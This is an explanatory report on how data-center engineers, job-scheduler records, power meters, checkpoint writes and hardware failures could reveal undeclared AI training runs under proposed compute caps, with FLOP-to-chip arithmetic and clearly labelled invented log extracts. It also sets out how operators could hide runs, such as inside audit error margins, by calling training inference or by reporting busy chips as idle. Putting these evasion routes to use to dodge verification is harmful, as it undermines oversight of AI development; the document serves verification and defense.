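# What data-center infrastructure engineers can see of undeclared AI training runs

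## What an undeclared training run is, and who runs the machines it would need

An undeclared training run is AI training that an agreement forbids or requires the operator to report, and that the operator has not reported. Training means computation that changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference means running a model with fixed weights to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. Both use the same chips, often in the same buildings, and most proposals to limit AI development depend on someone being able to tell them apart. Under such a proposal, a data center's operator files a formal declaration of how its chips are used, and a body called the verifier must decide whether to believe it.

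Suppose an operator has declared that a cluster of 4,000 chips serves the customers of a chatbot. Most of the customers live in nearby time zones, so the load should fall after midnight and rise in the morning. But an engineer on the night shift sees from the dashboards that 3,000 of the chips have run close to full power day and night for nine days, with one interruption. On the fourth day a server failed, all 3,000 chips went idle within seconds, and they restarted together twenty minutes later. Few requests are arriving from outside, while the cables between the chips are carrying almost as much data as they can. The engineer cannot read the software on the chips, and nobody has mentioned training. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a large overnight batch of documents or a stress test of new hardware. The operator may also be training a model without declaring it, which would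 be a breach if a rule requires the declaration.

### The rules

The strictest set of limits comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft relies on compute caps, which limit the total arithmetic allowed in one training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

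The draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For post-training, which is further training of an existing model, such as fine-tuning, the limit is 10^23 FLOP. Models older than the treaty count as existing, so nobody could substantially rebuild a powerful published model. Before a run between 10^22 FLOP and the applicable limit can start, the government concerned must report it, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about three times the proposed limit.

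An operator could therefore break this treaty with a run that is too large to be legal or an unreported run of legal size. The two would look alike on the machines except in scale and duration. The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips commonly used as a yardstick) to be in a declared facility. The verifier may ask the operator there to declare individual workloads, and may rerun some of them to check the declarations.

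The thresholds already in law are higher, and they impose duties on developers without capping the size of a training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares them. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to be open about their safety practices, report incidents and make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 also required reports above 10^26 FLOP. A developer that meets its duties may train as large a model as it can pay for. These duties fall on the developer, which need not be the company that runs the data center.

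No international cap on AI training is in force as of early December 2026. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met again in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither commitment limits the size of a training run, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist. There are therefore no past violations of an international cap to study, so any account of what engineers would notice has to be based on how the machines behave.

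### What the chips do during training and inference

A training run repeats one cycle, called a step, hundreds of thousands of times. A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Each step begins with the forward pass. The chips divide a batch of text among themselves, and at every position the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass takes about 2ND FLOP for a model with N weights and a batch of D tokens. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model was.

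The backward pass then works through the model's layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is a list of how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. At each layer, the chips perform two large multiplications, compared with one in the forward pass. The first of the two computes the gradient for that layer's weights, and the second computes the error to pass back to the layer before it. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, or 4ND, and the whole step takes about 6ND. Summed over all the tokens in a run, this gives the standard formula C = 6ND, which Rahman also uses to count training compute.

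Different groups of chips have worked on different text, so their gradients differ. The groups exchange and average their gradients over the back-end network, the fast network that joins AI chips to each other and is separate from the one that carries user requests. The optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into changes to the weights, then adjusts every weight slightly. This update takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory, because common optimizers store two running averages for each weight. Then the next batch begins. With 70 billion weights and 4 million tokens in a batch, a step takes about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP, so a run would reach 10^24 FLOP after about 600,000 steps.

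This cycle explains several of the night-shift engineer's observations. In ordinary training, no chip can start the next step until the averaging is finished, so thousands of chips work in lockstep and one failed server halts them all. They then restart together from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's averages that the software saves at intervals. The pace doesn't depend on user demand, so the load stays flat through the night. Within each step, the chips alternate between heavy arithmetic and waiting on the network, so their power draw rises and falls roughly once a second in a regular pattern called the iteration cadence.

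Inference runs only the forward pass, so it computes no gradients and leaves the weights unchanged. It has two phases. During prompt processing, the model takes in all of a user's text at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. The model then generates tokens one at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token. Because the arithmetic units are idle for much of this phase, operators process many users' requests together and use each fetch for all of them. A copy of the model usually fits on one server or a few, and separate copies exchange little data, so a failed server stops one copy while the others keep running.

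Scher and colleagues propose using the difference in network traffic as a control. They argue that training with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so a verifier could allow only slow cables and leave the chips able to do inference but not training. Rahman, who works at the same institute, cautions that low-communication training methods could in theory manage with less than 100 megabits per second, compared with the 400 gigabits or more that are standard in modern data centers. Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over connections that slow would cost about three times as much as the same run in one place. An operator with a good back-end network has no commercial reason to accept the extra cost, but one trying to hide a training run might.

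Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. The model first generates rollouts, which are outputs such as attempted solutions to math or programming problems. A program or another model scores them. A training step then changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, the software copies the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Generation often takes most of the chip time. An engineer who looked only at the generating machines would correctly conclude that they were doing inference, even though they were part of a training run.

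The draft treaty nevertheless treats the whole process as training, since it counts any computation that optimizes a model's parameters and lists reinforcement learning as an example. An inspector therefore cannot rule out a training run based on an engineer's statement that "most of the cluster was doing inference." The treaty's definition of FLOP refers to the mathematical operations done in training and post-training, but does not say whether to include those done for rollouts. Two people could honestly count the same run and get totals above and below 10^23 FLOP.

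### The people who run the machines

Infrastructure engineers are the operator's site reliability, cluster-operations, networking and facilities staff. They run the machines but do not design the models. Job titles vary between companies, and at a small operator one person may do two of these jobs. The division of work is still fairly stable, because each job has its own tools.

Site reliability engineers keep services available. They are on call day and night to find out why response times or error rates have crossed a limit. They work mainly from dashboards and logs. A chatbot's dashboards show how many requests arrive each second, how long users wait for the first token, and which machines are answering. Many also show GPU counters, which are readings each chip reports, such as power, temperature, memory use and utilization. These engineers know what normal customer traffic looks like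 because they are alerted when it becomes abnormal.

Cluster-operations staff run the job scheduler, the software (commonly Slurm or Kubernetes) that assigns chips to workloads and records who used what and when. They also set quotas and priorities, take faulty servers out of service, test repaired ones before putting them back, and install drivers and firmware. They can usually look up any job on the cluster and see its owner, size, start time and the reason it ended. Many also have administrator rights on the servers, but they don't necessarily read the code or data inside a job, which company policy, encryption or a customer's contract may prevent.

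Network engineers maintain the cables, the switches and the configuration that controls which machines can reach which others. Much of their work is finding faults, such as a failing optical connector, one among tens of thousands, that slows a link and the job using it. To find these faults, they use topology maps and switch counters, which record how much data passed through each port and how many errors occurred. They can see the volume and direction of traffic on the back-end network and the user-facing network, but normally not what the traffic contains.

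Facilities staff, the electricians, mechanical engineers and technicians who keep power and cooling running, have the least contact with the computing. They use the building management system and power meters to monitor coolant temperatures, pump speeds, the state of the backup generators, and the load on each electrical feed and sometimes each rack. They do not have or need a login to the job scheduler. If the operator leases its building, they may work for the landlord.

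Which systems an engineer can open also depends on how the business is arranged. If a cloud company rents out whole servers, the tenant may run its own job scheduler. The cloud company's engineers then see the rented machines and their health, but no list of jobs. An inspector who hears a report from "someone in operations" should first ask which systems that person logs into.

### Why verification proposals count on them

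Governments have few other ways to look inside a data center. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state has no reliable way to learn in detail what another state's computers are doing. They judge that rules on data center computation could not be verified if states adopted them today, though five years of serious effort could change that. Little had changed by December 2026, according to David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* says that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, and that a treaty to pause training would for now probably mean switching data centers off.

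Verification methods that rely on people are available sooner than those that rely on hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the policy institute RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips and two use devices attached to them, and all three can probably be circumvented until much more research is done. The other three rely on the workforce: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also includes whistleblowers among the ten methods it compares for detecting illegal training runs and data centers. The draft treaty's whistleblower protections cover contractors and suppliers as well as employees.

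Infrastructure engineers are well placed to see an undeclared run because they are already on site with working logins, and a large run cannot go on for long without them. A run near the proposed caps can occupy a cluster for weeks or months, during which servers overheat, memory fails and links drop. Each fault can stop the whole job until someone deals with it. Rahman lists easier maintenance among the reasons developers prefer to put their chips in one place. Infrastructure engineers also add to the already large number of people who work on a major model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and note that such lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers.

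However, people who work in a data center may not know what it is used for. Baker and colleagues say that information about an undeclared use of a known cluster would be held by the researchers who do the work, the officials who order it, the specialists who defeat any monitoring devices, and the staff who oversee or manage the cluster. They list maintenance staff only under a different violation, an undeclared data center. This distinction makes some sense, since a technician who services the pumps knows that the building exists but may know nothing about its workloads. But it may be too sharp, because the power meters that the same technician reads every day record a trace of what the chips are doing, even if nobody has thought to read them that way.

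An operator can also limit how many people know about the run. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and a small organization as natural ways to evade whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues call the reliability of all the personnel layers unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. They add that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs, although some who maintain the data centers may remain. The operator is more likely to mislead infrastructure engineers by telling them that the job is inference, because it needs them to keep the run going and cannot easily send them home for three months.

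## Converting a compute cap into chips, days and megawatts

Infrastructure engineers can count chips and hours, but treaties and laws set their limits in FLOP. One multiplication connects the two:

FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × model FLOP utilization × seconds

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it could do each second if its arithmetic units never had to wait for memory, the network or other chips. In practice they do wait, and model FLOP utilization is the share of the peak rate that a workload turns into useful model computation. According to Baker and colleagues, training runs commonly reach about 50%. An H100 has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations a second, so at a slightly more cautious 40% it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^18 an hour.

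Dividing 10^26 FLOP by that hourly figure gives about 70 million GPU-hours (one AI chip in use for one hour), or 100,000 H100s running for 29 days. The draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP is one-hundredth of that, so a run at the cap takes about 700,000 GPU-hours, or 1,000 H100s running for 29 days.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Adding its share of the surrounding processors, fans, network equipment and cooling brings the total to between 1 and 1.4 kilowatts, so a thousand H100s need 1 to 1.4 megawatts.

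Newer chips reduce all of these numbers except the FLOP. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks have a peak rate of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, two and a half times that of an H100. A rack holds 72 of them and draws roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts. At 40% utilization, each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 400 chips, which fit in six racks, would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

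| Training run | H100-hours | H100s for 29 days | Power | Blackwell chips for 29 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7,000 | 10 | 10–14 kW | 4 | 7–9 kW |
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 100 | 100–140 kW | 40 | 70–90 kW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | 1,000 | 1–1.4 MW | 400 | 0.7–0.9 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 10,000 | 10–14 MW | 4,000 | 7–9 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 100,000 | 100–140 MW | 40,000 | 70–90 MW |

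A run at 10^26 FLOP would occupy all 100,000 chips at a large site for a month. Everyone who works there would know that the machines were busy, so the operator could mislead them only about the reason. A run at 10^24 FLOP would need 1% of those chips for the same month, and it could pass for one more customer's work. In principle, all 100,000 chips could finish it in seven hours, but the operator would have to clear everything else off the site, and such a small training job would probably run inefficiently on so many chips. The draft treaty can tolerate undeclared clusters of up to 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

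### Starting from the machines

An engineer can also use the formula in reverse to estimate a run's compute from its chips and days. The 3,000 chips that the night-shift engineer watched for nine days had used 648,000 GPU-hours. If they were H100s training at 40% utilization, they had done about 9 × 10^23 FLOP and would pass the 10^24 cap within another day. At 30% utilization the total would be 7 × 10^23, and at 50% it would be 1.2 × 10^24, already over the cap. The engineer doesn't know the utilization, so they can't tell whether the run has broken the cap.

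The lower limits are easier to judge. At 40% utilization, those chips would have passed 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty begins to require approval, in under three hours. They would have passed the 10^23 limit on post-training in about a day. They would have passed both limits at any plausible utilization. If the chips were training a model, the operator needed approval, so an inspector can concentrate on whether they were training.

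Two mistakes in the peak rate can each double or halve the result. The first is using the H100 rate Nvidia advertises that is twice the 989 trillion figure. That rate applies only when half of the weights are zero in a fixed pattern, which is rare in training. The second is assuming the wrong number format. The 989 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so an 8-bit run could reach a cap in half the time. The gap is wider on some newer chips. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, puts 8-bit work on Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times the speed of 16-bit work. An engineer who doesn't know the format should calculate both totals and report the range.

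### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, a verifier applies the same arithmetic to a whole site, measuring how much computing the site did and checking that the declared work explains nearly all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on inputs to AI research needs something like this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

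Baker and colleagues set out three methods, all of which rely on sensors outside the chips. The simplest counts GPU-hours, for example with an electricity meter on the supply to each server. The verifier then works out how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilization)

The verifier must check the declared FLOP separately, either by calculating them from the declared model and data or by rerunning parts of the work. An error in the assumed utilization can still hide other work. Suppose a site runs 100,000 H100s for 30 days, or 72 million GPU-hours, and its operator declares a single training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the verifier assumes 40% utilization, it will attribute 70 million GPU-hours to the run, which is nearly the whole total. But if the run achieved 50%, it needed only 56 million. The verifier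 would then wrongly attribute 14 million GPU-hours to the declared run, enough for another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilization.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier assume the best utilization achievable in practice. This protects against cheating, but it can make an honest operator look guilty. If the verifier assumes 50% utilization and the operator reached 40%, 14 million GPU-hours appear to be missing when nothing is wrong. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping operators reach the assumed utilization.

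Inference makes the problem worse because its utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues, depending on the workload, hardware and software. An operator may also have a good reason to accept low utilization, since smaller batches use chips less efficiently but can shorten each customer's wait. The same declared number of tokens can therefore be consistent with very different numbers of GPU-hours. An operator that passes training off as inference would be claiming to do the kind of work that is hardest to check this way.

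The second method estimates compute from energy use. The verifier records the power the chips draw, adds it up over time to get joules, and multiplies by the number of operations a chip does per joule. An H100 drawing 700 watts at 40% utilization does about 5.7 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, so the chips in a run of 10^24 FLOP use about 490 megawatt-hours.

That conversion rate isn't constant. A chip's operations per second rise in proportion to its clock speed, but its power does not. The rate also depends on the number format, how much data moves to and from memory, and the temperature. Meta saw the throughput of its Llama 3 training vary by 1–2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues expect that a verifier may get several possible totals, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was doing inference. Metering the whole building adds error, because the verifier has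 to subtract the power used by cooling and everything else that isn't an AI chip. Metering each chip avoids this, but could mean altering the servers to fit thousands of meters.

Energy measurements also include repeated work. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many training programs discard some and recalculate them later. The recalculation uses power but doesn't count toward model FLOP. If a program repeats the entire forward pass, a step takes about 8ND operations instead of 6ND. A verifier that ignored this would find a quarter of an honest operator's operations unexplained. If the verifier allows for full repetition and the operator repeats nothing, the operator could do a third more work than it declared without creating a gap. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier could forbid repetition, but this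 would make training substantially less efficient. Inference has no backward pass, so it doesn't normally have this problem.

Failures also cause repeated work, because a run that restarts from a checkpoint has to redo everything since the last save. A run that saves hourly and crashes twice a day would lose about an hour a day on average, or 4% of its time. Infrastructure engineers can help estimate this loss because they handle the crashes and know roughly how often a job restarted.

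The third method compares the pattern of power or network traffic over time with the pattern that the declared workload should produce. Baker and colleagues suggest combining this method with GPU-hour counting, since a software change that raised utilization might also change the pattern. They warn that an operator might be able to fake a pattern.

### What a 6% error could hide

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a related kind of accounting for companies that agree to slow down. Each company would log the GPU-hours of every workload and publish how it divided its computing among customers, research and other uses, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too easy to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around the rules.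 In the blog version (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they say that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail", so 6% is better read as a target than as a measured result.

For example, a site with 100,000 H100s does about 10^26 FLOP in a month at 40% utilization. If the whole 6% error hid training, the hidden work that month would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for six runs at the draft treaty's cap or two the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Hiding a 10^26 FLOP run the same way would take about 16 months. An audit this accurate would therefore help enforce a 10^26 threshold reasonably well, but a 10^24 cap poorly. At a site this large, the error would have to fall below 1% before it could no longer hide one run at the cap each month.

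A run on a thousand H100s for 29 days is smaller than those Baker and colleagues designed their methods for. They define large-scale computing as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and warn that smaller uses could fall within the sensors' margins of error.

A gap that looks small in an audit is a lot of equipment to the engineers who maintain it. Six percent of the site is 6,000 H100s, or 750 servers with eight chips each, which draw 6 to 8 megawatts and need their failed parts replaced. The engineers don't know the utilization any better than the auditor does, but they can often say whether a particular row of servers was running.

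That knowledge is especially useful for checking reports of idle chips. Dean and Larsen count spares, chips that are down and newly delivered racks as idle, and in their example disclosure a company reports 7% of its computing as idle. An operator doesn't have to declare any work for idle chips, so it could hide a run by reporting busy chips as idle. At the 100,000-chip site, 7% would be 7,000 chips, which could do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. A facilities technician who walks past those racks each day and feels hot air coming out of them would know that the report was false.

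Mixed hardware adds another error. Dean and Larsen convert every kind of chip into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and would require companies to publish the conversion rates. But no single rate is accurate for every workload. If Nesov's figure for Rubin is right, a Rubin chip equals about 2.2 times as many H100s in 8-bit work as in 16-bit work, so the choice of rate could change a company's total by more than the 6%.

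### When powerful models need less computing

In December 2026, Anthropic released figures about its own training, which developers normally keep secret. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports on a post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, which says that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. backslashN quotes the post as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less," and says that the figures include reinforcement learning. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

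At 40% utilization, many of 2026's best models took fewer than 70 million H100-hours to train, so laws that apply only above 10^26 FLOP would not cover them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That threshold would reduce the smallest regulated run from 100,000 H100s for a month to 10,000.

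Better algorithms let an operator train a more capable model with the same compute, but they don't make a run of a given size harder to see. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 700,000 H100-hours however capable the resulting model is. To keep the same models out of reach as algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the cap, and engineers and verifiers would then have to find smaller runs.

People disagree about how fast this is happening. backslashN reads the figures as very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring chips, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that improvements in 2026 made pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, about three times as efficient. On that guess, a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP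 could now take 10^26, which still requires a large site. Because the gains multiply, three more improvements of the same size would reduce that to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or fewer than 4,000 H100s for a month. Baker and colleagues accept that no rule can keep a fixed level of capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while others prepare defenses.

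The companies' fleets are growing at the same time. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy about 5 billion hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 1.4% of those hours, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.014%. A run as small as the second would not show up in company-wide accounts, but it would be much more conspicuous to staff at the site where it took place, who look after a few thousand chips rather than millions.

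Some researchers would rather limit something other than FLOP. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss figures but listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. According to Radar Digital, one of Kaplan's concerns is that companies would turn to more reinforcement learning instead. Both a loss limit and a shift to reinforcement learning would make a breach harder for infrastructure engineers to recognize. They can't read loss from a power meter, because it appears in the developer's training logs, and a run with more reinforcement learning would spend more of its time generating rollouts, which look like inference.

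## Reading job schedulers and allocation records

The job scheduler records how many chips a run used and for how many hours, both of which an engineer needs to estimate the run's compute. On a shared cluster, researchers submit jobs to the scheduler instead of logging into servers and starting work directly. A job is a request for a number of chips, together with the program to run. The scheduler queues the job, ranks it by priority, and starts it when enough servers are free.

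Slurm comes from scientific supercomputing, where a job has a beginning and an end. Kubernetes comes from web services, where an engineer sets how many copies of a program should run and Kubernetes replaces any that fail. Operators who train models on Kubernetes usually add a batch queue, such as Kueue or Volcano, which makes Kubernetes work more like Slurm.

Both arrangements support gang scheduling, which gives a job all of its chips at once or none of them. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how this worked on a South Korean cluster of 63 servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, where the company Upstage trained a language model with 102 billion weights in late 2025. The training job needed 60 servers. If only 59 were free, the scheduler did not start the job, because the chips would have hung waiting for the missing ones.

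On a busy cluster, the scheduler has to make room for a large training run, and other users notice. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) examines 11 months of records from two Slurm clusters at Meta. One job on 1,024 chips failed and restarted 35 times, and its restarts interrupted other jobs 548 times, which gave the owners of those jobs a reason to ask what had displaced them.

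### What people enter and what Slurm records

Slurm's job history has more than a hundred fields. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that displays them, describes each one. An inspector should know where each field's contents come from.

| Source of the entry | Examples |
|---|---|
| The person submitting the job | Job name, comment, workload key (a free-text label for grouping jobs) |
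| Administrators | The accounts a user may charge, priority classes, administrator's comment |
| Slurm | Chips and servers allocated, start and end times, number of restarts, the server whose failure ended the job |

Slurm doesn't check whether a job's name is accurate, and someone can change the comment after the job has run. The job's recorded size and times are better evidence. An administrator could alter those too, but the altered entries would not match the power-meter readings and repair tickets.

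Slurm also keeps the full command that submitted the job and, if the site has enabled script storage, the job script. The user writes both, but they have to work for the job to run. A script that launches a well-known training program is therefore stronger evidence than a job name containing "inference."

The command's default settings can mislead because they show only jobs since midnight on one cluster, and only the latest record for each job number. A job that has restarted ten times appears once, with the time of its last restart listed as its submission time. To see the whole history, the engineer has to request duplicate records and set an earlier start date.

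### A training job and a serving fleet

The following extract is invented. An engineer printed it at 09:14 on March 20, with the duplicate records included.

```
JobID  User   Account   JobName  GPUs  Start        End          State      FailedNode
88213  rlang  chat-svc  heron    1024  03-02 09:14  03-04 02:41  NODE_FAIL  n0417
88213  rlang  chat-svc  heron    1024  03-04 02:52  03-06 21:08  NODE_FAIL  n0122
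88213  rlang  chat-svc  heron    1024  03-06 21:19  03-13 21:19  TIMEOUT    -
90471  rlang  chat-svc  heron    1024  03-13 21:24  -            RUNNING    -
```

The user named the job "heron" and charged it to the chatbot's account. Neither entry shows what the job does.

A job started on 1,024 chips in the same minute on March 2. On March 4, server n0417 failed, and the job stopped on all 128 servers although the other 127 were healthy. It started again at the same size 11 minutes later. The gap suggests an automatic restart, because Lablup's automatic retries came a median of 11 minutes after a failure, while restarts by hand took from 0 to 430 minutes. The same thing happened on March 6, when n0122 failed.

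On March 13, the job reached its seven-day time limit, and five minutes later the same user started an identical job under a new number. Meta's clusters also had a seven-day limit, and Kokolis and colleagues note that a training run of several weeks may therefore consist of several jobs. An engineer who looked up only job 90471 would think the work was less than a week old. Together, the four lines cover 18 days and about 442,000 GPU-hours. If the chips were H100s training at 40% utilization, they had performed about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

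The second invented extract covers one day of a chatbot service on Kubernetes. Each replica, or copy of the model, runs on one server with eight chips.

```
Time   Service     Replicas  GPUs  Event
04:00  chat-large        38   304  scaled down: low load
08:30  chat-large        71   568  scaled up: high load
08:47  chat-large        70   560  replica lost: server n0233 failed
08:53  chat-large        71   568  replacement replica started
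13:00  chat-large       118   944  scaled up: high load
23:30  chat-large        64   512  scaled down: low load
```

At 04:00, most customers are asleep and 38 replicas are enough. By 08:30, Kubernetes has added 33 more. When server n0233 fails at 08:47, the service loses one replica and the other 70 keep serving requests. Six minutes later, a replacement is running on another server, having only had to load a fresh copy of the weights. The fleet peaks at 118 replicas in the early afternoon and shrinks to 64 by 23:30.

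The change in size is the less reliable of the two differences. Some operators keep a serving fleet at a constant size because they have already paid for the chips, so a constant size in the records doesn't show training. The response to a failure is better evidence, since independent replicas don't technically need to stop when one fails.

### Checkpoint writes

A training run also leaves a pattern in the storage system's records. On the cluster that Lablup describes, the chips were more than 99% busy, except for a brief dip about every 2 hours and 13 minutes. At each dip, the software saved a checkpoint, writing about 1.3 terabytes to storage in about 18 seconds. Lablup counted 523 saves over 55 days, and the stored data grew by about 510 terabytes in that time.

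A checkpoint's size roughly indicates the model's size. If the software stores each weight and its two optimizer averages as 4-byte numbers, the checkpoint needs 12 bytes per weight. A model with 102 billion weights would then need about 1.2 terabytes, close to what Lablup measured. The weights alone, in the 2-byte format common for inference, would take about 0.2 terabytes. Serving a model involves reading a file of that size whenever a replica starts, but it doesn't require writing a much larger one every two hours.

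Data reads also follow a pattern. After each restart, the Korean cluster read checkpoint and training data at up to 230 gigabytes a second for about 25 minutes, then read almost nothing until the next restart.

An engineer may miss the saves if the monitoring is too coarse. Lablup took readings every 30 seconds, barely often enough to catch an 18-second save, and a five-minute average would have smoothed it out. The interval between saves can also change within one run. It rose to 3.3 hours when Upstage began training on longer texts and fell to 1.4 hours in the last phase.

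### Why failures reveal large jobs

A large job relies on so many parts that one of them soon breaks. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI clusters, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips in which each network link lasts five years on average. Five years is about 44,000 hours, so with 100,000 links the first failure should come in under half an hour.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's largest training run, on up to 16,384 H100s, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If the interruption rate is proportional to the number of chips, a run on 1,000 chips would be interrupted about every two days.

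Newer figures differ from this by less than a factor of two. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on later training at Meta. A job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and the paper puts the rate on 100,000 chips at one failure every 18 minutes. The table scales each figure to 1,000 chips, assuming eight chips per server for the 32,000-chip job.

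| Source | Chips in the job | Time between interruptions | Scaled to 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8 hours |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51 hours |
| Lablup | 480 | 56 hours | 27 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30 hours |

The sources count different events. Lablup's figure covers every abnormal end to a training session, including those caused by software errors, on hardware that was new at the time. Kokolis and colleagues studied older A100 chips in clusters that researchers shared for many kinds of work. The two figures from Salpekar and colleagues differ by nearly a factor of three after scaling, so failures may not be proportional to the number of chips.

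A run at the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would take 700,000 H100-hours. It would be interrupted about 14 times at the Llama 3 rate, and from 8 to almost 90 times at the other rates. At the Llama 3 rate, a run at the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would be interrupted once or twice, and a run of 10^22 FLOP probably not at all. Engineers can therefore detect a run near the cap from its failures, but will often miss the smaller runs that the treaty would also require operators to report.

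By the same arithmetic, a synchronized training job on the 3,000 chips that the night-shift engineer watched for nine days should have stopped about 13 times at the Llama 3 rate, or 8 times at the lowest rate in the table, but the engineer saw only one interruption. Automatic restarts may have dealt with the others too quickly for the dashboards to show them, or the chips may not have been running one synchronized job. The scheduler's restart records would help to show which explanation is right.

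### What staff learn from repairs

An interrupted training job can recover without an engineer finding out about it. Of the 466 interruptions to the Llama 3 run, including planned ones, only three needed significant manual work. Software on Meta's research clusters tests every server every five minutes, removes any that fail a serious check, and restarts their jobs elsewhere. A technician who later replaces the faulty chip may see only a server name and an error code.

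Staff learn more about a job when automatic recovery fails. On the Korean cluster, automatic retries restarted training in 4 of 12 recovery attempts, and one series of retries failed 30 times in a row. Staff restarted the job by hand in 17 of 21 recoveries, sometimes after a long delay because the failure came at night or on a weekend.

Slow servers take even more attention, because just one can slow the whole job without producing an error. Lablup's operators found them by comparing the speed of different training sessions. They placed small jobs on the suspect servers to keep the scheduler from using them for the large job. To do this, they had to know that the large job existed, how many servers it needed and how fast it should run.

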